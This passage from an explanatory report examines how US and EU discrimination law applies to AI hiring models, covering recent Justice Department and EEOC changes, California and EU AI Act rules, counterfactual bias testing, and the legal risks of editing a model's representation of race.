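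The Justice Department now reads the law much more narrowly. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the law prohibits only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The opinion also presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job. According to the Justice Department, claimants must prove that the specific practice directly caused the gap and identify an equally effective alternative that would produce a smaller gap.

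Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that the opinion does not bind courts or change the statute, but will influence which cases the government brings and what it argues. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends the older reading in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She thinks any screening tool should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

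The EEOC has also removed its guidance on AI hiring tools from its website, the National Law Review reports. According to its agenda, the agency expected to take final action in November 2026 on withdrawing the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, effective January 2027. Employers could still face private lawsuits and state law.

If courts adopted the department's view, access would matter more. Counterfactual pairs could help a claimant prove causation, but finding an equally effective alternative may require retraining the model. Rejected applicants almost never have the data to do that, though Obermeyer and colleagues did.

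California's Civil Rights Council rules on automated hiring decisions took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply existing discrimination law to these systems and cover proxies, which they define as characteristics closely correlated with a protected one. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The rules don't require any particular test, but a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. Ignoring a bias that testing found could therefore count against an employer, in addition to the test results themselves.

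The European Union's AI Act treats many systems for employment, education and essential services as high-risk. Their providers must examine training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document the design and testing, and declare the system's accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups. This is closer to requiring error rates by group than anything in the New York rules. Providers of hiring systems generally assess their own compliance. Authorities can demand source code only when they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

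These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, days before the original deadline of August 2. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadline as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment. The deadline for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates is August 2, 2028.

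### A dependence with no gap in outcomes

A model can depend on race without producing a gap between racial groups. Whether this counts as discrimination depends partly on whether it changes anyone's treatment.

A model's dependence on race can change individual decisions without changing selection rates. Suppose switching Black applicants' names to White ones turns 50 rejections into invitations and 50 invitations into rejections. The selection rates stay equal, so a disparate-impact claim would probably fail. But Title VII also prohibits treating an individual worse because of race, and since 1991 plaintiffs have been able to establish liability by showing that race was a motivating factor. The 50 applicants who would have been invited under a White name could argue that it was. They would still have to show that the model responded to race and not just to any change of name, and it is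 unsettled how courts should apply the idea of a motive to a model's weights.

Balanced overall results may also hide a gap at one stage of a selection process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result did not excuse a promotion test that had screened out a disproportionate share of Black candidates.

In the other case, the dependence appears only when an auditor alters the activations. The mortgage decisions that Tripathy and Buckmann flipped by extreme steering would be weak evidence of discrimination, because no applicant was assessed by a model steered that way. Real applications that triggered the same change would be much stronger evidence.

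EU law suits counterfactual testing better. Its directive on racial equality defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. A well-built pair estimates how the same applicant would have been treated if their race were different. The definition does not require intent.

The Justice Department's emphasis on intent could make internal evidence more important in the United States too. If an auditor reports that a model marks down Black applicants and the employer keeps using it unchanged, the report could become evidence about the employer's intent. The model's internal dependence on a protected trait such as race does not by itself prove that the employer meant to discriminate.

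### Editing a model's representation of race

Neutralising race inside a model could itself draw a legal challenge, because the developer uses racial data to build the edit and applies it for its effect on racial groups. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* reports that the Justice Department's opinion also objects to race-conscious adjustments made to reduce statistical disparities. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex.

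In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done much better. The majority held that an employer could do this only if it had strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* describes a reply to the department from former EEOC leaders. They object that the department's opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and ignores how the majority reconciled disparate-treatment and disparate-impact claims.

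Editing a model before deployment differs from changing results after an exam because the same formula applies to every applicant, no one has a score to lose yet, and the system does not need to know anyone's race. The purpose also differs if the developer wants to stop the model from using race, not to reach a target ratio. But the edit can move applicants in opposite directions. In the earlier worked example with gender, neutralising lowered a woman's score by one point and raised a man's by one. A challenger could call that an adjustment based on sex, and the developer could reply that the edit removed an adjustment the model was already making.

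The direction of the original bias also matters. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, the unedited models favoured Black candidates, so neutralising race removed a racial preference. A government lawyer who objects to race-conscious decisions would have at least as much reason to object to the unedited model as to the edited one.

A developer considering such an edit should keep the test results that justify it and compare the edit with less contentious options, such as removing an irrelevant input or choosing a better label. The choice of remedy can be race-conscious even when the edited model no longer responds to race, so the developer needs legal advice before using the edited model on real applicants.
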